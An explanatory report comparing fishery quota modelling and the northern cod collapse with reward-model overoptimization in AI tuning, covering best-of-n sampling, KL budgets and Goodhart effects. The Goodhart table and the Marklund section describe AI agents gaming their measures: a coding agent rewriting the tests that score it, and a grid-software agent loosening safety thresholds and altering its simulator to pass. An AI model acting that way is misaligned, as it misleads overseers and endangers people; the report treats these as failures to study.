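# What fishery collapses teach about optimizing AI systems on uncertain models

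## How catches are set and how AI systems are tuned

In many fisheries, governments set catch limits using a mathematical model of the fish population. No one can count the fish directly, so these models rely on estimates, some of which have been badly wrong. Some of the world's largest fish populations, most famously the northern cod off Newfoundland, collapsed while managers were following advice from such models.

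Developers of AI systems follow a similar procedure. Once a language model has learned to predict text, they tune it so that its responses score higher on some measure of quality. For many tasks that measure is a second model, which the developers trained on examples of human judgment, and it too is partly wrong. Past a certain point, raising the score can make the responses worse. In both fields people pick the option that an estimated model rates highest, which tends to favour whatever the model overrates. Fisheries scientists have worked with the idea of a largest safe catch for about a century, while careful measurements of the problem in AI systems go back only a few years.

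### The Schaefer model

A stock is a fish population that managers treat as one unit, such as the cod along one stretch of coast. Its biomass is the total weight of its fish, and its spawning biomass is the weight of its mature fish. The harvest rate is the share of the biomass that fishing removes in a year, so taking 20,000 tonnes from a stock of 100,000 tonnes is a harvest rate of 0.2.

The most widely used simple model of a stock comes from the fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer. Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*, applied it to the Pacific halibut and the California sardine. The model ignores the age and size of the fish and follows only their combined weight. Next year's biomass is this year's biomass, plus a year's growth, minus the catch:

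B(next year) = B + rB(1 − B/K) − C

Here B is the biomass, C is the catch, and K is the carrying capacity, the biomass at which an unfished stock settles. The number r is the stock's maximum yearly growth rate, which it approaches when the stock is very small. The growth term rB(1 − B/K) already subtracts natural deaths from the biomass added by new and growing fish.

When B is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the stock grows at a rate of nearly r a year, but growth in tonnes is low because there is little biomass. Growth is also low when B is close to K, because the bracket is close to zero. Growth in tonnes peaks at exactly B = K/2, because the curve is a symmetrical parabola. Putting K/2 into the growth term gives r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. A fleet that takes this amount every year from a stock of K/2 removes just what the stock adds, so the biomass stays constant. This catch is the maximum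 sustainable yield (MSY), the largest that can be taken every year indefinitely under the model. Dividing rK/4 by K/2 gives the corresponding harvest rate, r/2.

A stock with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes stops growing at 1,000,000 tonnes, its unfished size. It grows by 75,000 tonnes a year at a biomass of 750,000 tonnes, by 100,000 at 500,000, and by 75,000 again at 250,000. The MSY is therefore 100,000 tonnes, at a biomass of 500,000 tonnes and a harvest rate of 0.2. The fleet can take a steady 75,000 tonnes a year from a stock of either 750,000 or 250,000 tonnes, but the smaller stock requires more effort because the fleet must catch three tenths of the fish each year instead of one tenth. If the harvest rate stays at 0.4 or higher, the catch exceeds growth at any biomass and the stock shrinks toward zero.

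A modeller who picks the Schaefer curve partly decides which biomass gives the largest catch before looking at any data. Tsikliras and Froese (2019), in *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, describe two alternatives. Fox's 1970 model puts the peak at 37% of carrying capacity, and Pella and Tomlinson's model has a third parameter that allows the peak to fall at any biomass.

According to Tsikliras and Froese, the United States made MSY the scientific basis of its High Seas Policy in 1949, five years before Schaefer's paper gave a way to calculate it, and an international conference in Rome adopted it as a goal in 1955. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliged its signatories to apply MSY in their own waters.

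### From data to a catch limit

Scientists estimate r, K and B in a stock assessment, which fits a population model to data. *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), a summary from the US ocean agency NOAA, lists the data under abundance, biology and catch. Biology covers growth, reproduction, movement and natural deaths, and catch means everything that fishing removes.

The abundance data usually come from scientific surveys, in which vessels sample the sea according to a statistical plan. Where there are no surveys, assessors can instead use the fleet's catch rate, which is the amount of fish caught per unit of effort, such as an hour of trawling. If the stock halves, the catch rate should halve too. But fishing crews, unlike survey vessels, go where they expect to find fish, and NOAA cautions that assessors must allow for the biases in catch rates.

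An archived NOAA page, *Stock Assessment Basics*, describes the result of fitting a model as the past abundance and fishing mortality most consistent with the data. With the Schaefer model, the assessor tries values for r, K and the starting biomass, runs the equation forward through the recorded catches, and compares the resulting biomass estimates with the survey or catch-rate series. The assessor then adjusts the values to make the mismatch as small as possible.

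This works only if the stock's history contains enough variety. The record of a lightly fished stock covers only one side of the parabola, and many different curves fit it about equally well. Tsikliras and Froese write that no one can determine the MSY of a stock until fishing has pushed it well past the peak. If that is right, managers of a new fishery have to set catches in the years when the data are least useful for locating the optimum.

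Where scientists know the ages of the fish, they replace the Schaefer model with age-structured models, which track each year's brood separately and need far more data. Both kinds of model yield an estimate of current biomass and a target harvest rate. Managers multiply the two to set the permitted catch, so an error in the biomass estimate causes a proportional error in the catch. In the example above, a rate of 0.2 applied to an estimated 500,000 tonnes allows a catch of 100,000 tonnes. Had the estimate been 400,000 tonnes, the same rate would have allowed 80,000.

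NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes how the United States works down from this figure. A regional council first calculates the overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to MSY. Its scientific committee then recommends a lower figure to allow for scientific uncertainty. The council sets the annual catch limit at or below that recommendation, and may set an even lower target because catch reports can be late or wrong and fleets sometimes exceed the limit. NOAA carries out about 200 assessments a year for more than 500 managed stocks, so many limits rest on an assessment more than a year old.

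### Training a reward model on preferences

AI developers tune a policy, which is the AI model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. They want the policy to give good responses, but they have no formula for "good", so they collect comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one.

From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the reward model is itself a language model with an added output that produces a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2:

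P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make these probabilities best fit the recorded choices, much as an assessor adjusts r and K to fit the modelled stock to the survey. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

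The score is a proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) formulate the task as one where no one ever observes the true reward and the developer has only a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons.

### Raising the score

Developers have two common ways to get higher-scoring responses. One is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters. The training program draws responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, then repeats with the changed policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, for example, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses to each of 120 prompts at every step and compared each score with the others for the same prompt. A run of about 100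 steps produced about 96,000 scored responses.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's parameters. The program draws n responses from the original policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Setting n to 1 is the same as ordinary sampling, while at n = 1,000 the user sees only the top-scoring response out of a thousand.

To compare light tuning with heavy tuning, researchers usually measure how far the tuned policy has moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, they divide its probability under the tuned policy by its probability under the original and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over responses that the tuned policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the original policy gave some response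 once in a thousand tries and the tuned policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Many developers include the KL divergence in training by maximizing the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a number they choose. The exact solution, given in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), is to multiply each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The smaller β is, the further the policy moves from its starting point toward responses the reward model scores highly. Developers can instead cap the divergence, as in the formulation of Aouad and colleagues.

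For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy can be derived by ranking responses. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original policy's responses that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is therefore the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 in one experiment and reached only about 10 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

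Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-n can always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is usually true of long free-form text but often not of short answers.

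KL divergences from different optimization methods also can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement.

### Where the scores come from in 2026

In mathematics and programming, tuning can work without a learned reward model, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Plesner and colleagues call training on such checkable results the method of choice for improving reasoning, and cite 2026 systems from Microsoft, DeepSeek and the Kimi team. This kind of reward is close to a direct measurement, though tests can still miss a fault.

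Medical advice, legal analysis and most writing have no such check. Developers increasingly score them with an AI judge and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the task. In the medical tasks that Plesner and colleagues used, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria, divided by the total of the positive weights. Some criteria describe bad behaviour and have negative weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek also scores tasks differently depending on whether they are easy to verify. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for those that are. For the rest, the company stopped using a conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. Instead, the model being trained judged responses against rubrics, and training improved its judging as well.

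An AI judge is still a learned model with errors, so the comparison with fisheries plausibly extends to it. But Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both tested the older kind of reward model, trained on pairwise comparisons, so applying their measurements to rubrics and judges is an extrapolation.

### The corresponding parts

| Fisheries | AI tuning | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Reward model | A fitted estimate that stands in for something no one can observe in full |
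| Catch | Optimization pressure: more draws, more training steps, more KL divergence | The quantity that people increase to gain more |
| Scientific survey | Fresh human judgment of the tuned policy's responses | Evidence on how things stand now |
| Catch limit | Divergence budget | A cap on the second row |

The pairings in the table are inferences that still need to be tested. The word "fresh" in the third row matters because the human judgments used to train the reward model were usually about responses from an earlier policy. Once tuning has changed the responses, those judgments are out of date, like an old survey used in a stock assessment. The second row fits least well, because fishing uses up the stock but optimization does not use up the reward model.

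## Why the best option on an estimated model disappoints

Suppose a fisheries ministry can open one of three stocks to fishing. Each could really yield 100,000 tonnes a year, but the ministry has only estimates, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20,000 tonnes. It opens the stock with the highest estimate. On average that estimate will be about 117,000 tonnes, so the ministry should expect a shortfall of about 17,000 tonnes, even though none of the three estimates is biased upward. With 30 stocks, the highest estimate would average 141,000 tonnes.

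The option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if each option's estimate is right on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, so its average is at least that option's true value. The chosen option's true value is lower on average, because the chosen option is sometimes not the best one.

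The curse weakens as the differences between the options' true values grow relative to the error in the estimates. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average disappointment for three options as 0.85 standard deviations of the error if their true values are equal, 0.54 if the values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. Options close to an optimum usually have nearly equal true values, so the curse tends to be worst among them.

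Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the value expected before seeing it, with more shrinkage for less reliable estimates. A second paper took a similar Bayesian approach a year later, as a co-author recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). Suppose stocks of a certain kind yield 100,000 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. An estimate of 130,000 with a standard error of 40,000 shrinks to 106,000, while an estimate of 120,000 with a standard error of 10,000 shrinks only to 116,000. The ministry should therefore prefer the second stock, despite its lower raw estimate. If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, so the ministry makes the same choice but with a realistic idea of the yield.

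### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The fishing and AI examples below are this report's own.

| Type | What goes wrong | Fishing | AI tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
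| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | A ministry opens the stock with the highest estimate, which is probably too high | Best-of-n sampling keeps a response that the reward model overrates |
| Extremal | Selection leads to conditions in which the old relationship fails | Managers fit a growth curve to a lightly fished stock and still use it when the stock is depleted | Tuning produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data |
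| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing the goal | Hatchery releases raise the count of returning salmon, but wild salmon breed no better | Developers reward length because good answers tend to be long, and get padding |
| Adversarial | Another party acts on the measure for its own ends | Crews under-report their catch to stay within the limit | A coding agent rewrites the tests that score its work |

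Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional type is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. The others depend on circumstances, and several can occur together. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with legal reasoning models, training shifted every surface feature that the proxy reward favoured. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

Growing fisheries are prone to the extremal type. According to *Two Mechanisms That Make it Impossible to Maintain Peak-Period Yields*, a 1973 paper on Pacific salmon and other fish, a given harvest rate brings in more fish while the rate is rising than when it is steady. One reason is that much of the early catch is biomass that built up before fishing began, which the fleet can take only once. In the Schaefer model with r = 0.4 and an unfished stock of 1,000,000 tonnes, the first year at a harvest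 rate of 0.2 brings in 200,000 tonnes, twice the MSY. Managers who treated the early catches as normal would set the limit far too high.

### A fixed catch and a fixed harvest rate

Managers of a single stock choose a point on one estimated curve rather than choosing among stocks. If the curve is wrong, the harm depends on how they use it to set catches. For example, suppose a stock has a carrying capacity K of 1,000,000 tonnes and a present biomass of 500,000. Its managers believe that r is 0.4, which makes the MSY 100,000 tonnes, but r is actually 0.32 and the MSY is 80,000.

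Suppose they fix the catch at 100,000 tonnes a year. The stock shrinks by 20,000 tonnes, or 4%, in the first year. After five years about 396,000 tonnes remain, a decline that managers could easily put down to survey error. But growth in tonnes falls as the stock drops further below K/2, while the catch stays the same, so the losses get larger every year. About 255,000 tonnes remain after ten years and 48,000 after fourteen. In year 15 the stock runs out before the fleet has filled its quota.

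An error in the other direction does much less harm. If r were 0.48, the same catch would let the stock grow to about 704,000 tonnes, and the fleet would catch 20,000 tonnes a year less than it could. So even if managers are equally likely to guess too high or too low, the two errors do not cancel out.

Suppose they instead fix the harvest rate, h, at 0.2. The first year's catch is again 100,000 tonnes, but the catch then shrinks with the stock. The stock stops shrinking when growth equals the catch, at a biomass of K(1 − h/r). That gives 375,000 tonnes and a yearly catch of 75,000, which is 94% of the true MSY. In the Schaefer model, the share of MSY lost is the square of the proportional error in the harvest rate. The best rate here is 0.16, so 0.2 is 25% too high and the loss is 0.25², or about 6%.

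That result assumes that managers know the biomass. If they estimate 1,000,000 tonnes when there are only 500,000, they allow a catch of 200,000. The real harvest rate is then 0.4, which is above r, so a stock of any size cannot replace what the fleet takes. The stock falls to 380,000 tonnes after one year and about 92,000 after ten, and keeps shrinking toward zero. Managers cut the catch every year, but never by enough, because their estimate is still twice the true biomass. Knowing r would not have saved the stock, because a lasting twofold overestimate turns the ideal rate of r/2 into a real rate of r.

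Feedback from the stock can therefore correct an error in the growth model, but only if the stock measurements are sound. The same probably holds in AI tuning. New human judgments can reveal errors in a reward model, but not errors that the people judging share, such as mistaking a confident tone for accuracy.

### Fixed quotas and the argument over MSY

A fixed catch at MSY is dangerous even if managers know r exactly. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lecture in an open economics course, explains that growth matches that catch only at its peak, when the biomass is K/2. If a bad year pushes the stock below K/2, growth is smaller than the catch, and the stock keeps falling unless good years restore it. In the lecture's simulations, growth varies at random by about 15% from year to year. Over 100 years, stocks fished with constant effort fluctuated around K/2 and always recovered, while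 several fished with a constant quota collapsed.

In *Harvesting Natural Populations in a Randomly Fluctuating Environment* (1977), the ecologists John Beddington and Robert May made the general argument that the harder people harvest a population, the longer it takes to recover from a disturbance, and that constant quotas slow recovery more than constant effort does. In the Schaefer model with r = 0.4, an unfished stock makes up about 40% of the shortfall each year after a small disturbance. At a harvest rate of 0.2 it makes up 20%, and under a fixed catch at MSY it makes up nothing.

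The same year, the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin declared the whole idea dead in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), objecting to more than fixed quotas. Levinton, in *Is Fisheries Policy at Odds with Managing Marine Ecosystems?*, quotes Larkin comparing MSY to a religious movement's doctrine. One practical objection to MSY is that fleets often catch several stocks at once, and a harvest rate that suits the most productive stock is too high for the weakest. The 1973 salmon paper had already described how such mixtures produce fewer young fish than a single stock of the same size with the same optimum rate.

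In *Ask Dr Pauly*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly disagrees that MSY is dead. He holds that it remains the foundation of management, but that managers must reset the catch limit every year as the stock varies. The lingcod of the US Pacific coast, a case in QuantEcon's lecture, supports this view. Fishing stayed above the MSY rate for nearly three decades, and by 1993 the stock had fallen to about 27% of the biomass that supports MSY. After the authorities declared it overfished in 1999, a rebuilding plan based on MSY cut catches sharply. By 2004 the stock was back above that biomass, helped by an unusually large brood in 1999. The case shows that MSY can work as a reference point for catches that managers adjust, but it doesn't address the objection about mixed stocks.

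### The best of 1,000 responses

Best-of-n sampling is a direct case of the optimizer's curse, and one can calculate the size of the curse under simple assumptions. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response scores on average 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, above the mean.

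Half of the variation in scores comes from true quality and half from error, so on average half of the winner's lead is real. The true reward rises by about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of the lead is error. Choosing from the same 1,000 responses with a perfect reward model would have raised the true reward by 3.24.

Drawing a million responses raises the proxy reward to 6.9 and the true reward to 3.4. The gap between them keeps growing, but the true reward never falls. For normal distributions with independent error, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

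s × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true reward and E is the variance of the error. This is a straight line that slopes upward however large E is, so a response with a higher score is always the better bet. A noisy reward model wastes much of the effort but does no harm.

The score does become less useful for choosing among the highest-scoring responses. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that in the normal case, the correlation between score and true quality tends to zero among responses scoring above a rising threshold, even as their average quality keeps improving. They call this benign Goodhart. In the example above, the correlation is 0.71 across all responses but only about 0.24 among those scoring above 4.6. A developer who saw the correlation disappear could wrongly conclude that optimization had stopped helping.

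### When the true reward falls

In experiments, the true reward does fall under heavy optimization, so real reward models must have some other kind of error. The error may depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to that case by adding the covariance C between quality and error, which makes the slope (V + C)/(V + E + 2C). If the reward model overrates bad responses strongly enough, the slope is negative. With V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less true reward. But then the true reward falls from the start, and developers should soon notice. An early improvement followed by a decline is more deceptive, but a straight line cannot produce that pattern.

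*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example that can. A model has three possible outputs, labelled A, B and C here:

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of the outputs. Its serious error is giving the highest score to C, the worst output.

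Best-of-n sampling on these numbers improves the output at first and then makes it worse. The average true quality is 0.74 with one draw. It peaks at 0.84 with four draws, because the sampler usually finds an A and discards any B. But more draws make a C more likely to turn up, and the sampler always picks a C if there is one. By 19 draws the average quality is below where it started, and at 100 it is 0.47, even though the average proxy reward rises the whole time.

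This is a very small example of extremal Goodhart. A developer who tested the reward model on a few dozen ordinary outputs might never see a C. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in real systems. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality, but outside the range of the training data, superficial features come to dominate the score.

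### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors can also undo the gain. An error distribution has a light tail if the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with the error's size, as in a normal distribution, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly, as with extreme gains and losses in financial markets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether further optimization becomes merely useless (weak Goodhart) or harmful (strong Goodhart).

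*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when someone keeps only responses whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail, the average true quality of the kept responses returns to its original level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary response with a huge error than from an excellent response.

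A cap on the KL divergence does not prevent this. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A tuned policy could produce such a response once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 points and hardly change the average true reward. The divergence would be only about 0.00015 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling. If the error is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the proxy reward.

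Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how the training is done. They also examined two openly available reward models and found that the scores of ordinary responses looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed error. They then searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a divergence of about 13 nats for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and the search reached only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

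The more favourable results also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true quality is low. Selection then drives true quality down to its minimum, far below where it began. A somewhat lighter tail makes quality fall faster in this case, so a developer cannot judge the danger from the tail alone. Fisheries can have this kind of error too, because catch rates sometimes overstate a stock most when it is nearly gone.

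### Limits on safe optimization

Developers can try to avoid the fall by improving the reward model or by optimizing it less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a theorem about each approach. The paper studies an agent that knows its environment fully and maximizes a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. Its main premise is that such an agent would do far more damage by pursuing an arbitrary goal than by acting at random, since random behaviour rarely achieves anything, good or bad. A result counts as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold between what those two behaviours would produce.

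One example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but they could not list every trick in advance.

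The first theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / p

D is larger when good outcomes are rarer. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. D is divided by p because, if any one good outcome is probably out of reach, the proxy has to identify a great many of them. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the benchmark for pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A human comparison of two responses supplies at most one bit, so the developers would need at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement for a coding agent to be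 vastly larger.

The weak point is the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because they generalize from the cases they were trained on. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays as large. But this assumes that the outcomes in each cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running" would plausibly contain an attainable outcome in almost any environment, which would make p close to 1 and the requirement small.

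The theorem about optimizing less, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, however little information the designers can supply, some limited amount of optimization on some proxy will do better than the best uninformed policy. Too much optimization on the same proxy can still be catastrophic, so the best amount lies between none and too much, as the best harvest rate does in the Schaefer model. The proof shows that a suitable amount exists, but not how to find it.

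A nearly correct reward model may not be safe either. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), the same three researchers construct a simple case in which the reward function slightly conflates what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Optimizing that function leads to poor results when measured by the true reward.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no one can locate the turning point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization. They reason that developers cannot show their reward errors are harmless and should therefore expect harmful ones. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that collapse is likely, and the light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues measured are some evidence that it isn't. The claim about the turning point is stronger, because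 in the three-output example, an observer who saw only the proxy reward could not tell that quality had peaked at four draws.

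## How model-based quotas led to collapse

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where people have fished for them since about 1481. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the report of a panel appointed by the Canadian government, reports that the catch averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. European trawlers then began to fish the dense schools that gather offshore to spawn. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock collapsed for the first time.

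Canada took over management of the northern cod stock in 1977, when it extended its fishing zone to 200 miles, and tried to rebuild the stock with catch limits based on stock assessments. The stock grew until about 1984 and later shrank. By the time the government closed the fishery in July 1992, spawning biomass had fallen nearly a hundredfold, according to *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997). The government expected the closure to last two years but did not end it until 2024.

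Managers aimed to take about 20% of the fishable cod each year, a more cautious target than the 40% international managers had earlier aimed for. William Doubleday, a director general of science at the federal fisheries department, explained this to Parliament (House of Commons FISH Committee, *FISH Committee Meeting*, 1997). But Harris's panel found that fishing mortality had been at least double the intended level since 1977. This has the same effect as the twofold overestimate in the earlier Schaefer example.

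### Estimating the stock from its catches

The assessors worked mainly from catch records. Once all the cod born in a given year had died, the assessors could add up the catches from that group, add an allowance for natural deaths, and work out how many fish had been alive at each age. They could not do this for groups that were still alive, because many of those fish had yet to be caught. The estimate for the current year, which managers needed most, was therefore the least reliable.

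The assessors used two indices of abundance, an autumn survey by research vessels and the catch rates of large trawlers, to infer what share of the stock the fleet was catching. They then divided the catch by that share to estimate the size of the stock, so an error in the share caused an error in the estimate. For example, a catch of 266,000 tonnes, the limit from 1984 to 1988, would imply a fishable stock of 1.33 million tonnes if the fleet was catching 20% of it, but only 665,000 tonnes if the share was 40%.

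Both the survey and the Canadian trawler series began in 1978, when the stock was already depleted. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021) warn that managers who ignore earlier fishing come to see a depleted stock as normal and can set quotas too high.

### Misleading catch rates

Canadian trawlers became much more efficient between 1980 and 1985, as crews gained experience and owners bought better equipment. Assessors mistook the resulting rise in catch rates for growth in the stock.

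Harris's panel showed how much this mattered by estimating fishing mortality in 1988 from the trawler data alone, leaving out more of the early years each time. Fishing mortality, F, is an instantaneous rate, and the share of fish it removes in a year is roughly 1 − e^−F. The target of F = 0.2 therefore means removing about 18% of the fish each year.

| First year of trawler data used | Estimated F in 1988, ages 7–11 | Share caught in the year |
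|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 1980 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 1982 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 1985 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 1987 | 0.45 | 36% |

Every row is an estimate for the same cod stock in the same year. The estimate from the series that starts in 1978 is the most reassuring because that series includes the whole rise in fishing efficiency, which is mistaken for extra cod. Assessors eventually settled on a figure close to the one in the last row. The panel thought the error became apparent only once assessors had more years of catch rates and a longer survey series to compare them with.

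Even when the boats stay the same, catch rates can remain high while the stock as a whole declines, an effect fisheries scientists call hyperstability. Cod gather in schools and crews look for those schools, so the catch rate mostly reflects how dense the fish are where the boats go.

Suppose the catch rate is proportional to the square root of cod density. If the density halved, the catch rate would fall by only about 29%. If the density fell by 90%, the catch rate would fall by about 68%. An assessor who assumed the catch rate was proportional to density would then estimate that about three times as many cod remained as actually did.

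Cod density where the boats fished did not fall in proportion to the stock. In the early 1990s cod crowded into the Bonavista corridor, a migration route across the continental shelf off Newfoundland. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) describes a mass of cod there in June 1990 that covered about 37 by 56 kilometres and contained about 500 million fish. Nothing comparable appeared in the team's acoustic records, which went back to 1983. The mass formed again each winter and spring until 1992, but it was shrinking.

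In *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries* (1999), George Rose and David Kulka used the term hyperaggregation for this rise in the local density of fish as the stock declines. Catch rates on the southern fishing grounds therefore held steady or even rose while the stock was shrinking. This makes the catch rate worse than a noisy index, because it can move in the opposite direction from the stock. For example, if the catch rate is proportional to local density raised to the power of 0.5, it rises by 41% when density on the fishing grounds doubles, even if the stock has halved.

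A developer who watches the average proxy reward during tuning may be in a similar position, though this parallel is an inference. Trawler crews go where the fish are dense, and training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, so in both cases optimization determines where the data come from. A policy that gets better at raising its reward-model score can appear to be getting better at its task, much as improvements in trawlers looked like growth in the cod population.

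### The warnings of 1986

By 1986 the two indices disagreed. The survey had shown a decline since 1983, while trawler catch rates had risen. The assessors assumed the truth lay in between.

George Winters, who ran another research division in the department's Newfoundland office, objected in a paper for the department's scientific advisory committee that November. As Hutchings and colleagues recount, he pointed out that the assessors had not properly considered two other possibilities: both indices might be biased in the same direction, or only one might be biased. In the second case, averaging the two would still leave half the bias, and Winters said the assessors should discard the biased index unless they could measure its bias.

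Winters concluded that assessments had overestimated the stock since 1977, largely because they relied too heavily on trawler catch rates. Winters also challenged the official explanation that catches near the coast were poor because cold water had kept the cod away, and found that these catches had been lower when the offshore harvest rate was higher.

The committee agreed with much of this. It reported that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock, and that the catches needed to meet the target were 30 to 70% lower than those it had advised. Yet in the same document it described the uncertainty as "not unusual in comparison with the assessment of other cod stocks" and repeated the June assessment's prediction that the stock would grow. Researchers at Memorial University in Newfoundland also concluded in 1986 that fishing was much heavier than the department believed. The department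 dismissed their review, which an association of inshore fishermen had sponsored.

In autumn 1986 the research survey found so many cod that its index matched the one from the trawlers. Assessors used this result in the 1987 assessment, although Hutchings and colleagues argue that they should have distrusted it because the stock could not have grown so much in one year. Harris's panel later judged that the survey had probably found more fish because its timing had changed. The match between the two indices was therefore largely a coincidence, but it made the optimistic view look better supported.

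### From the advice to the catch limit

By early 1989, with two more years of data and a better statistical method, the department's own scientists had concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had thought. They calculated that the catch limit would have to fall by half to meet the target. The minister cut it by about 12%, from 266,000 to 235,000 tonnes, and appointed Harris's panel to investigate.

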